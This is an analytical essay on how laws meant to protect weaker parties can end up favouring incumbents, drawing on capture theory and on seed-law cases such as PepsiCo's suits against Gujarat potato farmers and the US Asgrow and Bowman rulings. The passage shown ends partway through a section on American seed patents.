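# How laws meant to protect weaker parties come to serve large firms, and what this means for drafting AI rules

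## What does it mean for a protective law to be turned against the people it protects?

In 2019 PepsiCo's Indian subsidiary sued several farmers in Gujarat for growing a potato variety the company had registered. It sued under India's Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act of 2001, which also promises farmers the right to save, use and sell their own seed.

A protective law is a statute, or a clause in one, whose stated purpose includes shielding a weaker party from a stronger one. Its intended beneficiaries may be farmers, authors, users of online services or small software firms. The law turns against them when a stronger party uses it to gain an advantage over them. That stronger party is often an incumbent, an established firm with a large market share. Critics have made this complaint about plant variety law, the ban on breaking digital locks and data protection law, and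 now make it about rules for AI. Some of these complaints are much better supported than others.

### Four questions to ask of any case

1. Whom did lawmakers mean to protect?
2. Who uses the law now?
3. Against whom do they use it?
4. Would that group be better off without the law, or with a differently drafted one?

Preambles and legislative debates usually show whom lawmakers meant to protect, and court files and registers show who uses the law against whom. It is harder to tell whether the protected people would be better off without the law, because nobody can observe what would have happened. The comparison is still necessary, since a statute may lead to ugly lawsuits against farmers and yet leave farmers better off overall. In that case, repeal would hurt them and redrafting might help.

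Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a similar baseline for regulatory capture, the process by which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they govern. They call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regime, and weak when industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but still leaves the public with a net gain. By this definition, even a rule that officials wrote purely to please an industry counts as weakly captured, as long as the public still benefits overall. Carpenter and Moss consider the effect on the public as a whole, whereas the fourth question concerns the protected group. A seed law might lower food prices for everyone and still leave small farmers worse off.

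Three things can be mistaken for a reversed law. The first is a law that was meant to protect someone else. A steel tariff raises costs for car makers, but it was passed to protect the steel industry. The second is ordinary enforcement of a valid right. A breeder who sues a rival seed company for copying a registered wheat is using the statute as intended, and even a suit against a farmer may be ordinary enforcement if the farmer was running a commercial seed business outside the exemption. The third is a rule that is simply expensive. A safety standard that adds five per cent to everybody's costs may be a bad standard, but it is a reversed law only if the burden disadvantages the people the standard was supposed to help.

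Two of the best-known examples only partly fit this pattern. Plant variety statutes exist primarily to give breeders exclusive rights in new varieties, and India's Act added rights for farmers. Congress wrote the American ban on breaking digital locks to protect copyright owners, who include film studios and record companies as well as individual musicians and novelists. Breeders and studios that enforce these laws are therefore intended beneficiaries too. Critics can fairly make only the narrower charge that lawmakers promised a second group an exemption or a safeguard, and that the promise failed in practice.

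### Five routes

A protective law can work against the people it is meant to protect in at least five ways, and a single case may involve several of them. The examples below are invented.

1. The stronger party comes to hold the new right and enforces it. *A law gives folk singers a right in their recorded voices; a record label acquires that right through its standard contract and sues the singers for posting their own concerts.*
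2. The weaker party has an exemption, but it works only as a defence: a legal entitlement that people can use only after someone sues them, and that they usually have to prove. *A beekeeper may lawfully repair a patented hive, and a judge confirms it two years and a year's income after the manufacturer sued.*
3. A contract or another statute bypasses the exemption. *Shops have a legal right to export their sales records from an online marketplace, whose terms of service make every shop waive it.*
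4. Fixed compliance costs, which are about the same for a small firm as for a large one, fall hardest on small firms. *A compulsory audit costs $200,000 a year, which is 20% of revenue for a firm with sales of $1 million and 0.02% for a firm with sales of $1 billion.*
5. The law serves as a pretext, a lawful reason given for conduct that has another main motive. *A taxi platform cites passengers' privacy when it refuses drivers their own trip records, a week after the drivers asked for them to dispute their pay.*

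Four older bodies of theory explain why these things might happen. Most of this work is about railways, oil, liquor and car dealers, and none of the four covers all five routes.

### How the rules get written

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists now call this "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase.

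Stigler treats regulation as something that industries buy from political parties with the votes and resources those parties need. Voters have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a few dollars, while the industry that gains from it has good reason to organise. Industries often seek rules instead of cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it. His main prediction is therefore that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

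Stigler's own tests were modest. One looked at the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s. States set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker results. Stigler conceded that they were "not robust", and more than half the coefficients were statistically insignificant. An essay in the economics publication ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of the article.

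Popular versions of the theory tend to leave out that Stigler expected small firms to have more influence under regulation than in an open market, because political decisions take account of their political strength. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. An industry can therefore capture its regulator without the biggest firms taking the gains, so a claim that a rule favours incumbents needs separate evidence.

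In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle predicted that a rule lasts when one group wants it for moral reasons and another profits from it. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because the bars are their competition. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, the bootleggers gain a market, and officials get a rule that is easy to administer.

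Yandle made the argument's most useful point for protective laws sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*: bootleggers care much more about the details of a rule than about its principle. They want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not on drinking it. Yandle's example was the US Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups mostly welcomed the requirement, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal, because their cleaner competitors lost their advantage. In a law to protect authors or farmers, the equivalent details would be who may own the right, who pays to register it, and whether existing products are exempt from the new duty.

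Yandle called the theory crude, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against it, because almost any law that passes has some sincere supporters and some who profit. Yandle reported, for instance, that the timber company Weyerhaeuser earned 81% more in one quarter after the government closed federal forests to protect the spotted owl. But a company that played no part in the closure would have benefited from the same rise in timber prices. Weyerhaeuser did employ biologists to look for owls on land other than its own, which is more suggestive of involvement. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* adds that the 1983 account leaves out voters.

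### When higher costs help the firm that pays them

A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a dominant firm facing a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm gains if a measure raises the price at which it can sell its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. The measure might be an advertising race, a bidding war for labour, a product standard or government regulation. The paper notes that a mandatory standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that seeks it.

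The size of the price rise follows from their equations. Suppose a rule adds an amount Δc to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit. If the dominant firm holds its output steady, the market price rises by

Δp = Δc × s / (s + d)

where s is the extra quantity the small firms supply when the price goes up by one cent, and d is the quantity by which consumers cut their purchases. Take a rule that adds 10 cents per unit for small firms and 3 cents for the incumbent, with s three times as large as d. The price rises by 7.5 cents. The incumbent earns 4.5 cents more on every unit, while the small firms' extra unit now costs 10 cents more and sells for only 7.5 cents more. Nobody has to leave the market for this to pay, and the incumbent doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war.

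The argument about raising rivals' costs does not carry over neatly to fixed compliance costs. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional models concern variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. An annual audit fee doesn't change the cost of the next unit, so a small firm that stays in business has no new reason to charge more. The fee helps the incumbent mainly when it drives some small firms out or keeps others from starting, a possibility that Salop and Scheffman mention. Testing for this effect requires a count of firms entering and leaving the market, which compliance bills alone don't provide.

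Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two such cases from Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory and holds a milder version of it. In the first, requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective may be good for health on balance, but large companies can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The second is the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which he says led many smaller banks to exit. However, the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the law's share of those exits needs to be measured separately.

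Scheffman later became one of the theory's more careful critics. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, he and Higgins stress that even in theory the effects are ambiguous, since a cost-raising strategy may raise or lower prices and may even raise the victims' profits. The theory also offers no way to tell such a strategy from fair competition that happens to hurt rivals. Scheffman had learned this as a government economist on a case against the eight largest US oil companies, which were accused of squeezing independent petrol sellers. In their files, the companies often worried about the independents and hinted at plans to shut them out. But sales figures showed that the independents were growing, largely because the big companies were selling them more fuel.

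### Why frequent litigants do well

The remaining theory concerns what happens after a law passes. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divided litigants into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who fight many similar cases. In a wider sense, a repeat player is any party that litigates or lobbies often enough to spread its costs and shape the rules over time. An insurance company is a repeat player, unlike most people who make claims against it.

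Repeat players write the standard contracts, keep specialists on hand and can withstand losing any single case. Most importantly, they can use litigation to shape the rules, while a one-shotter wants the money or the verdict. A repeat player can settle the cases it expects to lose and take the promising ones to judgment, so precedents gradually come to favor it even if the judges are fair.

Galanter's best illustration, taken from Stewart Macaulay's research, is the "Good Faith Act", a protective law that let American car dealers sue manufacturers over cancelled franchises. A manufacturer could spend $40,000 on lawyers in a case it could have settled for $10,000, to get a favourable reading of the statute for later disputes. It settled the cases where the facts favoured the dealer and fought the others. Even when the weaker side wins, it may not get paid. In a survey of 195 individuals who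 had sued successfully in two Manhattan small claims courts, only half of those who received a judgment collected it, while those who settled collected in 82% of cases.

This theory applies most directly to exemptions that work only as defences. It also predicts that some disputes will leave no court record, since Galanter suggested that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up without a fight. A small number of lawsuits against farmers or repairers is therefore poor evidence that a law isn't being used against them, though it doesn't prove that it is.

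Galanter presented all this as conjecture. Lempert (1999), in *A Classic at 25*, made the main objection, which is a good one: nobody had separated the benefits of repeat play from those of wealth and power. Habitual criminal defendants are in court constantly and do worse for it. In one large study of US federal appeals, the federal government won 51.3% of the appeals it brought, businesses 30.8% and individuals 26.1%. The gap between businesses and individuals is under five points, and governments may win for reasons that don't apply to other repeat players. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead" and Its Heirs* cites a large body of research in which repeat players do succeed more often, but most of it uses organisations as a proxy for repeat players and individuals as a proxy for one-shotters. This research solidly supports the claim that organisations beat individuals, but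 leaves open whether the cause is practice or money. The answer matters for repairs, because money to pay for a lawyer would fix a lack of wealth, while a lack of practice would call for something like an association that can sue on behalf of thousands of farmers.

### What a claim of capture has to show

Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. By their definition it requires intent and action by the industry itself, so the fact that an industry benefits from a rule is, in their words, "deeply insufficient". They ask for three things:

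- an account of the public interest that someone could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- industry action, taken on purpose, that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Much of the classic evidence for capture is weak. For decades, writers have quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made useful to the railroads. Carpenter and Moss note that the letter, one man's forecast, provides no direct evidence of what the Commission went on to do. They are equally unpersuaded by the economist Kip Viscusi, who saw large textile firms stop opposing a cotton dust standard once they had complied with it and inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia or public support would also explain the standard's survival. They also quote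 the economist Roger Noll's warning that because every regulation redistributes income, a search for winners will always find some. In their concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they call the weakness of the evidence an open secret in the field and cite Richard Posner's 1974 complaint that research on capture had not been systematic.

The same caution applies to newer predictions. For example, *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that large technology companies are likely to shape the AI rules meant to constrain them.

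The four questions set a lower bar than this standard because they don't cover intent. A law can work against farmers or authors because a legislature drafted an exemption badly or put the burden of proof on the wrong side, even if nobody lobbied for it. That would be a reversal without capture. To call it capture as well, a critic would need lobbying records, drafts or correspondence linking the bad clause to the firms that gained from it.

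## How could PepsiCo sue Indian farmers under a farmers' rights law?

India's Act lets a company that registers a seed variety stop others from producing or selling it, but also lets farmers save, sow and sell it much as they did before the Act. The farmers' right doesn't prevent the company from suing, and a judge has to decide which right covers the case. PepsiCo sued farmers under its right as the registrant in 2018 and 2019. It dropped the suits within months, but a dispute over its registration lasted until August 2026.

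### The rights on paper

According to its preamble, India's *Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act, 2001* is meant both to recognise what farmers have contributed to conserving and improving plants and to protect breeders so that they invest in research. The preamble also cites TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. *Farmers' Rights Under India's Plant Variety Protection Regime* (Khandelwal, 2026) explains that TRIPS obliges member countries to protect plant varieties by patents, a special system or both, and that India chose a special system.

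Under section 28, a breeder who registers a variety gets the exclusive right to produce, sell, market, distribute, import or export it. For a crop such as the potato, the certificate lasts six years, and the breeder can renew it for up to fifteen years in total. Anyone who produces or sells the variety without permission infringes the right, and the breeder can sue them for an injunction and either damages or a share of the profits.

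Under section 39(1)(iv), farmers may save, replant, swap, give away or sell seed from their harvest, even if the variety is protected, just as they could before the Act came into force. That baseline is generous because India had no statutory breeders' right before then. However, farmers may not sell "branded seed", meaning seed in a package or container labelled as a protected variety. A farmer who grows a registered potato can therefore keep some tubers to plant next season and sell the rest in a plain sack, but not in one marked with the registered name.

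The wording also gives farmers' rights under section 39 priority over the breeder's right under section 28, because section 28 is "subject to" the rest of the Act and section 39 applies "notwithstanding" anything else in it. The Act's definition of a farmer includes anyone who cultivates crops personally or directly supervises someone else who does, with no limit on acreage or commercial sales.

Section 42 protects farmers who infringe a breeder's right without knowing it exists, but to avoid an injunction or damages, a farmer has to prove that ignorance in court. A farmer can hardly use this defence twice, since anyone who has received a summons knows about the right from then on.

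Section 34 lets any interested person ask the Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Authority to revoke a registration. The section lists eight grounds, including incorrect information, an ineligible holder and missing documents. The last, section 34(h), is that "the grant of the certificate of registration is not in the public interest".

### The suits against the Gujarat farmers

FL 2027, also known as FC5, is a low-moisture potato that PepsiCo uses for Lay's chips. PepsiCo applied to register it in February 2011, and the Registrar granted the certificate on 1 February 2016 (Agarwal and Mani, *Plant variety protection*, 2024).

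PepsiCo then sued at least nine farmers in two districts of northern Gujarat. It filed four of the suits on 5 April 2019, claiming 10.5 million rupees (1.05 crore) from each farmer for growing and selling the variety without permission, according to the Indian Express' *PepsiCo offers out of court settlement to farmers it sued* (2019). The company alleged that the four had obtained the seed from its licensed growers in Punjab, the Business Standard's *Hot potato* reports. A commercial court in Ahmedabad ordered them to stop growing the variety before hearing their side. According to Firstpost, the order was to last until a hearing on 12 June, and the court appointed an officer to investigate.

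PepsiCo claimed 1.05 crore rupees from each of the four farmers, about $150,000 at the exchange rate of the time. *Chip and Del(hi) High Court* (2023), a post on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, describes the defendants as owning a few acres each. A household earning, say, 250,000 rupees a year would need 42 years' income to pay that amount. One of the farmers told the German broadcaster DW, in *Patents on plants threaten farmers*, that he could never have paid it. He also said that he hadn't known the potato's name or that PepsiCo claimed rights to it. If a court had believed him, he would have owed nothing under section 42. The identical claims are also odd, because damages would normally depend on how much each farmer had grown and sold.

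Three weeks after filing those suits, PepsiCo offered to settle. The Financial Express' *Battle of rights* (2019) reports that the farmers could either promise not to use the variety or sign an agreement to buy the seed from PepsiCo and then sell the crop. Both options would have replaced the statutory exemption with a private agreement. A farmer who took the first would have given up the freedom that section 39 gives, and an independent grower who took the second would have become a contract grower.

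Farmers' groups campaigned nationwide against the suits, and in early May 2019 PepsiCo announced it would withdraw them, citing discussions with the government. Rural Voice's *Supreme Court Verdict on PepsiCo-Potato Farmers Disappointing* reports that the withdrawal was unconditional, although SpicyIP calls it a settlement. No court ruled on whether section 39(1)(iv) covered what these farmers had done.

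### Seven years of argument over the registration

In June 2019 Kavitha Kuruganti, a farmers' rights activist, asked the Authority to revoke the registration of FL 2027. She cited mistakes in PepsiCo's application and argued that the suits were against the public interest. The Authority accepted all her main grounds, and the Delhi High Court then rejected them in two stages.

| Ground for revocation | Authority, December 2021 | Single judge, July 2023 | Division Bench, January 2024 |
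|---|---|---|---|
| PepsiCo applied for a "new" variety when FL 2027 was already on the market | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| PepsiCo gave the wrong date of first sale | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| PepsiCo did not properly document its right to apply | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| The registration was against the public interest | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

The documents concerned who owned the rights to the potato. Robert Hoopes, who bred it in the United States, had assigned his rights to a company that later became Frito-Lay North America, a PepsiCo affiliate. The Authority found that the deed had no stamp or witness's signature, and that Frito-Lay had never assigned anything to PepsiCo's Indian subsidiary. On the public interest, it held that PepsiCo had caused the farmers hardship by suing them without being a legitimate breeder or successor, reports Mondaq,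 a legal commentary site.

The single judge upheld the revocation because of the documents and the date of first sale. PepsiCo had given that date as December 2009, but the potato had been on sale in Chile since 2002. In the judge's view, an applicant could not excuse incorrect information by showing that the correct information would have led to the same result. The judge rejected the public interest ground, however, because PepsiCo's suits, even if frivolous, did not show that the registration itself was against the public interest.

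PepsiCo and Kuruganti both appealed, and on 9 January 2024 a Division Bench of two judges restored the registration. The bench noted that a registration "may" be revoked under section 34, which makes revocation discretionary. It confined the power to cases in which the holder or the variety was ineligible from the start. An existing variety can be registered within fifteen years of its first sale. PepsiCo had applied in time whichever date of first sale was used, so it gained nothing from the error. The bench also accepted a 2019 letter from Frito-Lay as sufficient evidence that PepsiCo had permission to apply.

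The bench based this reading on an earlier patent ruling, because the revocation clause in India's Patents Act has similar wording, as the law reporter SCC Online explains. Kuruganti has argued that the plant variety Act differs from patent law because Parliament designed it to balance breeders' rights against farmers' rights. SpicyIP's *The Taste of Triumph* (2024) nevertheless argues that the bench was right to overturn a poorly reasoned decision, but criticises it for leaving open what should happen to companies that make such errors in future.

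The bench found nothing to show that the suits were vexatious or part of a predatory tactic. Kuruganti had pointed out that PepsiCo filed them, and the Authority had noted that PepsiCo later withdrew them, but neither had produced evidence of the company's purpose. The bench held that suing to protect a registered right is not in itself intimidation.

The Supreme Court of India agreed in *Kavitha Kuruganti v. PepsiCo India Holdings Pvt. Ltd* (2026 INSC 811), leaving the Division Bench's judgment in place in a short order of 5 August 2026. The two judges clarified that any farmer whom PepsiCo sues may claim protection under section 39(1)(iv) in that suit, and must "prove that they come under its cover". They said they could not stop PepsiCo from going to court if someone infringed its rights.

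### What a farmer has to do when the company sues

The law gives farmers a broad entitlement on paper, but the order treats it as a defence. A new suit over a registered potato variety would go roughly as follows.

1. The company files in a district court or higher. It can prove its registration with a certified copy of the register entry, which the court must admit without further proof.
2. The court may grant an injunction before it hears the farmer, and may attach the farmer's property to secure possible damages. If the injunction is still in force at planting time, the farmer loses that season's crop of the variety, whatever the court decides later.
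3. The farmer claims section 39(1)(iv) and has to prove the facts behind it. Khandelwal lists the likely questions, which include whether the material was farm produce, what the farmer did with it and whether anyone sold it as branded seed.
4. A farmer who proves all this wins that suit. The next farmer whom the company sues has to prove the facts again, though a ruling from a higher court on what section 39 means would help.

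Section 44 of the Act exempts farmers from fees before the Authority, the Registrar and the High Court, but it doesn't list the district courts, where infringement suits usually begin. The exemption covers only official fees, so a farmer still has to pay for a lawyer. The Act's infringement chapter has no penalty for a breeder that sues a farmer who turns out to be protected by section 39.

Galanter's theory of repeat players fits parts of this dispute. PepsiCo can spread its legal costs over many seasons and growers, while each farmer has one case and a farm at stake. PepsiCo also withdrew its suits before any court could interpret section 39, as a repeat player would if it feared a bad precedent. But it did so during a national campaign against the company and after talks with the government, which would explain the withdrawal just as well.

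It is uncertain how a court would rule on the merits. According to Sharma (2026), in *Who owns the potato in your chips?*, PepsiCo says it doesn't act against ordinary small farmers, only against growers who allegedly produce the potato commercially for rival chip makers. Section 39 doesn't make this distinction. It expressly allows farmers to sell their produce, and the only sale it rules out is of branded seed. PepsiCo reportedly complained about farmers growing and selling potatoes, not branded seed.

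PepsiCo could reply that the entitlement covers only a farmer's own produce, not potatoes grown under contract to a rival company from tubers that company supplied. The argument would be stronger if the farmers had grown potatoes this way, but no court has tested whether they did. The Act also gives a breeder a reason to sue growers even when its real dispute is with a competitor. Infringement means producing, selling, importing or exporting the variety without permission, and a chip maker that only buys and fries the potatoes doesn't obviously do any of these.

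PepsiCo's position is unclear. Sharma reports that its counsel said nobody else can grow the variety without permission. Yet according to Kuruganti, the company told the Supreme Court that it would allow farmers to exercise their rights under section 39(1)(iv). If the company keeps to that statement, a farmer who grows FL 2027 from saved, unbranded seed should face little risk of being sued.

### Did PepsiCo abuse the law?

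There are good arguments for the courts' answer. A breeder that risked its registration by suing would have a right it could not safely enforce, and some defendants who call themselves farmers may really be running seed businesses. Revocation would also be disproportionate, because it would end PepsiCo's rights against everybody, including competing seed companies, over how it treated nine growers. And section 34(h) refers to the *grant* of the certificate, which came before most or all of the conduct Kuruganti complained about.

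Kuruganti called the Supreme Court's decision "deeply disappointing" and said that it upheld farmers' rights "in letter but not in spirit". *SC upholds PepsiCo's potato variety registration* (Shagun, 2026) reports her objection that farmers must now prove in court a right that Parliament has already given them. The prospect of a ₹1.05 crore claim may lead a farmer with a few acres to give up the variety, however good the defence. The effect could reach beyond potatoes, because farmers informally supply a large part of India's seed (39% of national demand, according to SpicyIP).

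The courts decided that PepsiCo should keep its registration, which was reasonable on the evidence before them. They found only that nobody had proved PepsiCo sued in bad faith. The Division Bench said that anyone alleging a vexatious suit should prove it in the appropriate forum, but the most obvious forum was the infringement suits, which had ended in May 2019. Kuruganti's complaint is stronger as a criticism of how section 39 works than as an argument for revocation under section 34(h), because a farmer with a sound claim to the exemption can still face an injunction, legal costs and years of uncertainty.

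In 2023, when PepsiCo seemed to have lost its registration because of errors in its paperwork, SpicyIP asked what would have happened if the holder of a legitimate certificate had sued the farmers. PepsiCo has been such a holder since January 2024. The farmers can no longer rely on the technical errors that briefly protected them, so their protection now depends on sections 39 and 42.

None of this makes farmers worse off than they would be without the Act. TRIPS requires India to have some form of plant variety protection, so the realistic alternative is a different statute that might well be less generous to farmers. Many countries follow the UPOV convention, an international treaty on breeders' rights that India has not joined. Khandelwal notes that its 1991 version lets members make an exception for farm-saved seed only within reasonable limits and while safeguarding breeders' legitimate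 interests. Indian farmers would probably be worse off under that model. There is also no evidence here of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Parliament wrote a strong exemption, and the problem is the procedure for using it.

### Who uses the register

The Authority had granted 10,018 certificates by 31 October 2025. Just over half of them, 5,038, were for farmers' varieties, which are traditional varieties that farmers developed in their fields, or wild relatives and local types that they know well. The Authority highlights this share. By that count, farmers would seem to be the main users of the law.

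Rural Voice's *Amending India's Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act*, by a law and policy analyst, gives two reasons for caution. First, the Authority registers these varieties as "extant" (already existing), so registrations could dwindle once farmers have registered the existing stock. Second, before a registered variety reaches the market, someone has to get it through the state committees that release varieties, then multiply, package and sell the seed. Public institutions give farmers little help with this, and the formal seed industry remains the main supplier of protected varieties. Some farmers have also chosen not to register varieties because they object to exclusive rights in plants.

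A table in *Plant Variety Rights in India* (Kandpal, Kumara and Mishra, 2025) divides the 8,616 certificates granted up to 2024-25 into those for new varieties and those for the rest.

| Holder | New varieties | All certificates | Potato certificates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Private companies | 1,084 | 2,116 | 25 |
| Public institutions | 194 | 1,792 | 17 |
| Farmers | 0 | 4,708 | 1 |

Private companies therefore held about 85% of the certificates for new varieties, and farmers held none. About 70% of the farmers' certificates were for rice, but farmers have begun to register a wider range of crops. Kandpal and colleagues measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each crop's share of certificates and equals 1 when every certificate is for the same crop. For farmers, the index fell from 0.98 in 2009–2014 to 0.36 in 2019–2024.

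The count also has little bearing on the potato dispute, because a certificate gives a farmer or a village rights only in their own variety. It doesn't protect a farmer whom a company sues for growing one of the company's varieties. That protection is meant to come from section 39(1)(iv).

### The review of the Act

The government has begun to consider amendments. In December 2024 the Authority approved a twelve-member committee, chaired by R. S. Paroda, a former head of India's national agricultural research council, to examine the Act and its rules. The official reason is that twenty years of practice have revealed problems with implementation and provisions that need clarifying. The committee, whose members include seed industry representatives, consulted companies, public bodies and farmers' groups until the end of October 2025. According to Rural Voice, it had not yet sent its recommendations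 to the agriculture ministry by then.

The seed industry has repeatedly asked for amendments in its favour, including a single national licence that would combine the requirements of the plant variety, seed and biodiversity laws. Such a licence could save companies paperwork without changing farmers' rights. A change to section 39 would affect farmers far more, and could help or hurt them. Parliament could limit the exemption to small or non-commercial growers, which would write PepsiCo's distinction into the law, or it could require a breeder to show that a farmer falls outside the exemption before a court grants an injunction.

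## What happened to the right to save and share seed in the United States and Kenya?

Indian farmers have a broad exemption that is hard to use. American farmers had a narrower one, which now has little effect for the biggest field crops. Congress and the Supreme Court narrowed it further in the mid-1990s, and in 2001 the Court confirmed that seed companies could use ordinary patents, which have no such exemption. In Kenya, the restrictions on saving and sharing seed came mainly from seed certification, which the government defends as a protection for farmers. A Kenyan court struck down much of the certification system in November 2025.

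### The farmer's exemption in the 1970 Act

Before 1970, public institutions did most American crop breeding, and private companies mainly multiplied and distributed the resulting seed. *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (Fuglie and MacDonald, 2023), a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) article, explains why companies did so little breeding. Farmers could replant part of their harvest, and some sold it to neighbours as seed, so a company that bred a better soybean might sell it to each customer only once. Hybrid corn was the exception because its offspring don't perform like the parent, so farmers buy new seed every year.

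The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 gave breeders of other crops a certificate, which now lasts twenty years, with the exclusive right to sell a new variety for planting. As in India, breeders were the main intended beneficiaries, and two other groups got exemptions. Researchers and rival breeders could use a protected variety to develop new ones. Farmers could save seed and replant it on their own land, and could also sell saved seed to other farmers, as long as both buyer and seller mainly grew crops for purposes other than seed. (Fuglie and MacDonald write that the Act stopped unlicensed sales between farmers, but that describes the law after 1994.)

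The Act set no explicit limit on how much seed a farmer could sell. In 1990 Dennis and Becky Winterboer, who farmed in north-west Iowa, planted 265 acres with two soybean varieties that the Asgrow seed company had protected. They harvested 12,037 bushels and sold 10,529 of them as seed, enough to plant some 10,000 acres. They charged an average of $8.70 a bushel, about half of Asgrow's price.

Asgrow sued, and an appeals court held that farmers could sell up to half of a crop as seed. In 1995 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one, holding that farmers may sell for planting only seed "saved for the purpose of replanting" their own acreage (Fed Circuit Blog, *Asgrow Seed Co. v. Winterboer*).

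Justice Antonin Scalia reached this limit in two steps. First, the Act made it an infringement to multiply a protected variety "as a step in marketing" it for growing. The Winterboers argued that marketing meant advertising and organised promotion, but Scalia read it as ordinary selling, so farmers who grew a crop in order to sell it as seed were infringing. Second, the exemption allowed the sale only of "such saved seed", which Scalia took to mean seed that farmers had set aside for their own fields. They could still sell that seed if they changed their planting plans.

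The Winterboers would have needed about 280 bushels to replant the same 265 acres, under 3% of what they sold. This estimate uses the rate of roughly a bushel an acre implied by the figures in the opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to preserve sales between neighbours.

The suit was ordinary enforcement of the Act rather than an abuse of it, since the Winterboers ran a substantial business selling seed at half the breeder's price. Congress did more than the suit to restrict farmers who might sell a few sacks to a neighbour. In October 1994, three months before the ruling, it ended the right to sell saved seed from varieties with new certificates, which brought the Act closer to the 1991 version of the UPOV convention on breeders' rights. *Asgrow* therefore applied only to older certificates. Farmers kept the right to replant saved seed on their own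 land.

### How patents bypassed what was left

A utility patent, the ordinary kind of American patent, has no exemption for replanting or breeding. The Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms in 1980, and the patent office began applying that ruling to plants in 1985. One could still argue that Congress had meant breeders of seed crops to use the 1970 Act, with its exemptions, instead of patents.

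In *J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred* (2001), the Supreme Court held by six votes to two that plants sold as seed could be covered by ordinary utility patents. J.E.M., a dealer in Iowa, had resold bags of Pioneer's patented hybrid corn without a licence. When Pioneer sued, J.E.M. argued that the patents were invalid because Congress had created separate systems for protecting plants. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the Patent Act covers anything people make that is new, useful and non-obvious, and that nothing in the 1970 Act made certificates the only way to protect plant varieties. He saw no conflict between the two laws, because a patent is harder to get than a certificate and so may reasonably give stronger rights. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that a breeder could now avoid the exemptions for farmers and researchers by taking out a patent.

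Breyer was right about the effect. A company can hold both a certificate and a patent on the same variety, and someone exempt under the certificate still needs permission under the patent.

| Use of the protected variety | Certificate before the 1994 amendment | Certificate after it | Utility patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer replants the harvest | Allowed | Allowed | Needs a licence |
| A farmer sells saved seed to another farmer | Allowed, up to the amount saved for the farmer's own land | Needs permission | Needs a licence |
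| A breeder crosses it to develop a new variety | Allowed | Allowed | Needs a licence |

The best-known farmer to lose under patent law is Vernon Hugh Bowman of Indiana. For his main soybean crop, Bowman bought Monsanto's patented Roundup Ready seed, which survives the weedkiller glyphosate, and obeyed the licence, which forbade replanting. For a riskier second crop late in the season, he wanted cheaper seed, so he bought and planted ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, a depot that sells beans for food and feed. Most came from neighbours who grew Roundup Ready, so when he sprayed glyphosate, the resistant plants survived. He saved their seed and repeated this for eight seasons.

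Monsanto won $84,456 in damages. Bowman argued that Monsanto's patent rights had ended with the first sale, since buyers of a patented article may generally use or resell it as they like. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this freedom doesn't extend to making copies. Bowman could eat the beans, feed them to animals or resell them, but planting them made new patented beans. Justice Elena Kagan rejected the argument that the beans had copied themselves, because Bowman had chosen to plant, spray and harvest them.

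Bowman's case is weak evidence that patents took away the exemption, though critics often cite it as proof. The 1970 Act treats a buyer who plants grain sold for food or feed as knowing that this infringes, so Bowman might well have lost even if the beans had been protected only by a certificate under that Act. Patents more clearly took the exemption away from farmers who buy patented soybeans from a dealer and want to replant part of the harvest, which the 1970 Act allows but the patent licence forbids.

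### Seed prices, concentration and research

From 2016 to 2020 the United States issued 2,028 plant variety certificates and 5,010 utility patents for new crop varieties, according to Fuglie and MacDonald. Utility patents, which have no farmer's exemption, outnumbered certificates, which have one, by about five to two. Some varieties have both. The United States also issued 5,137 plant patents, a separate type of right that companies use mainly for flowers, ornamentals and some tree crops.

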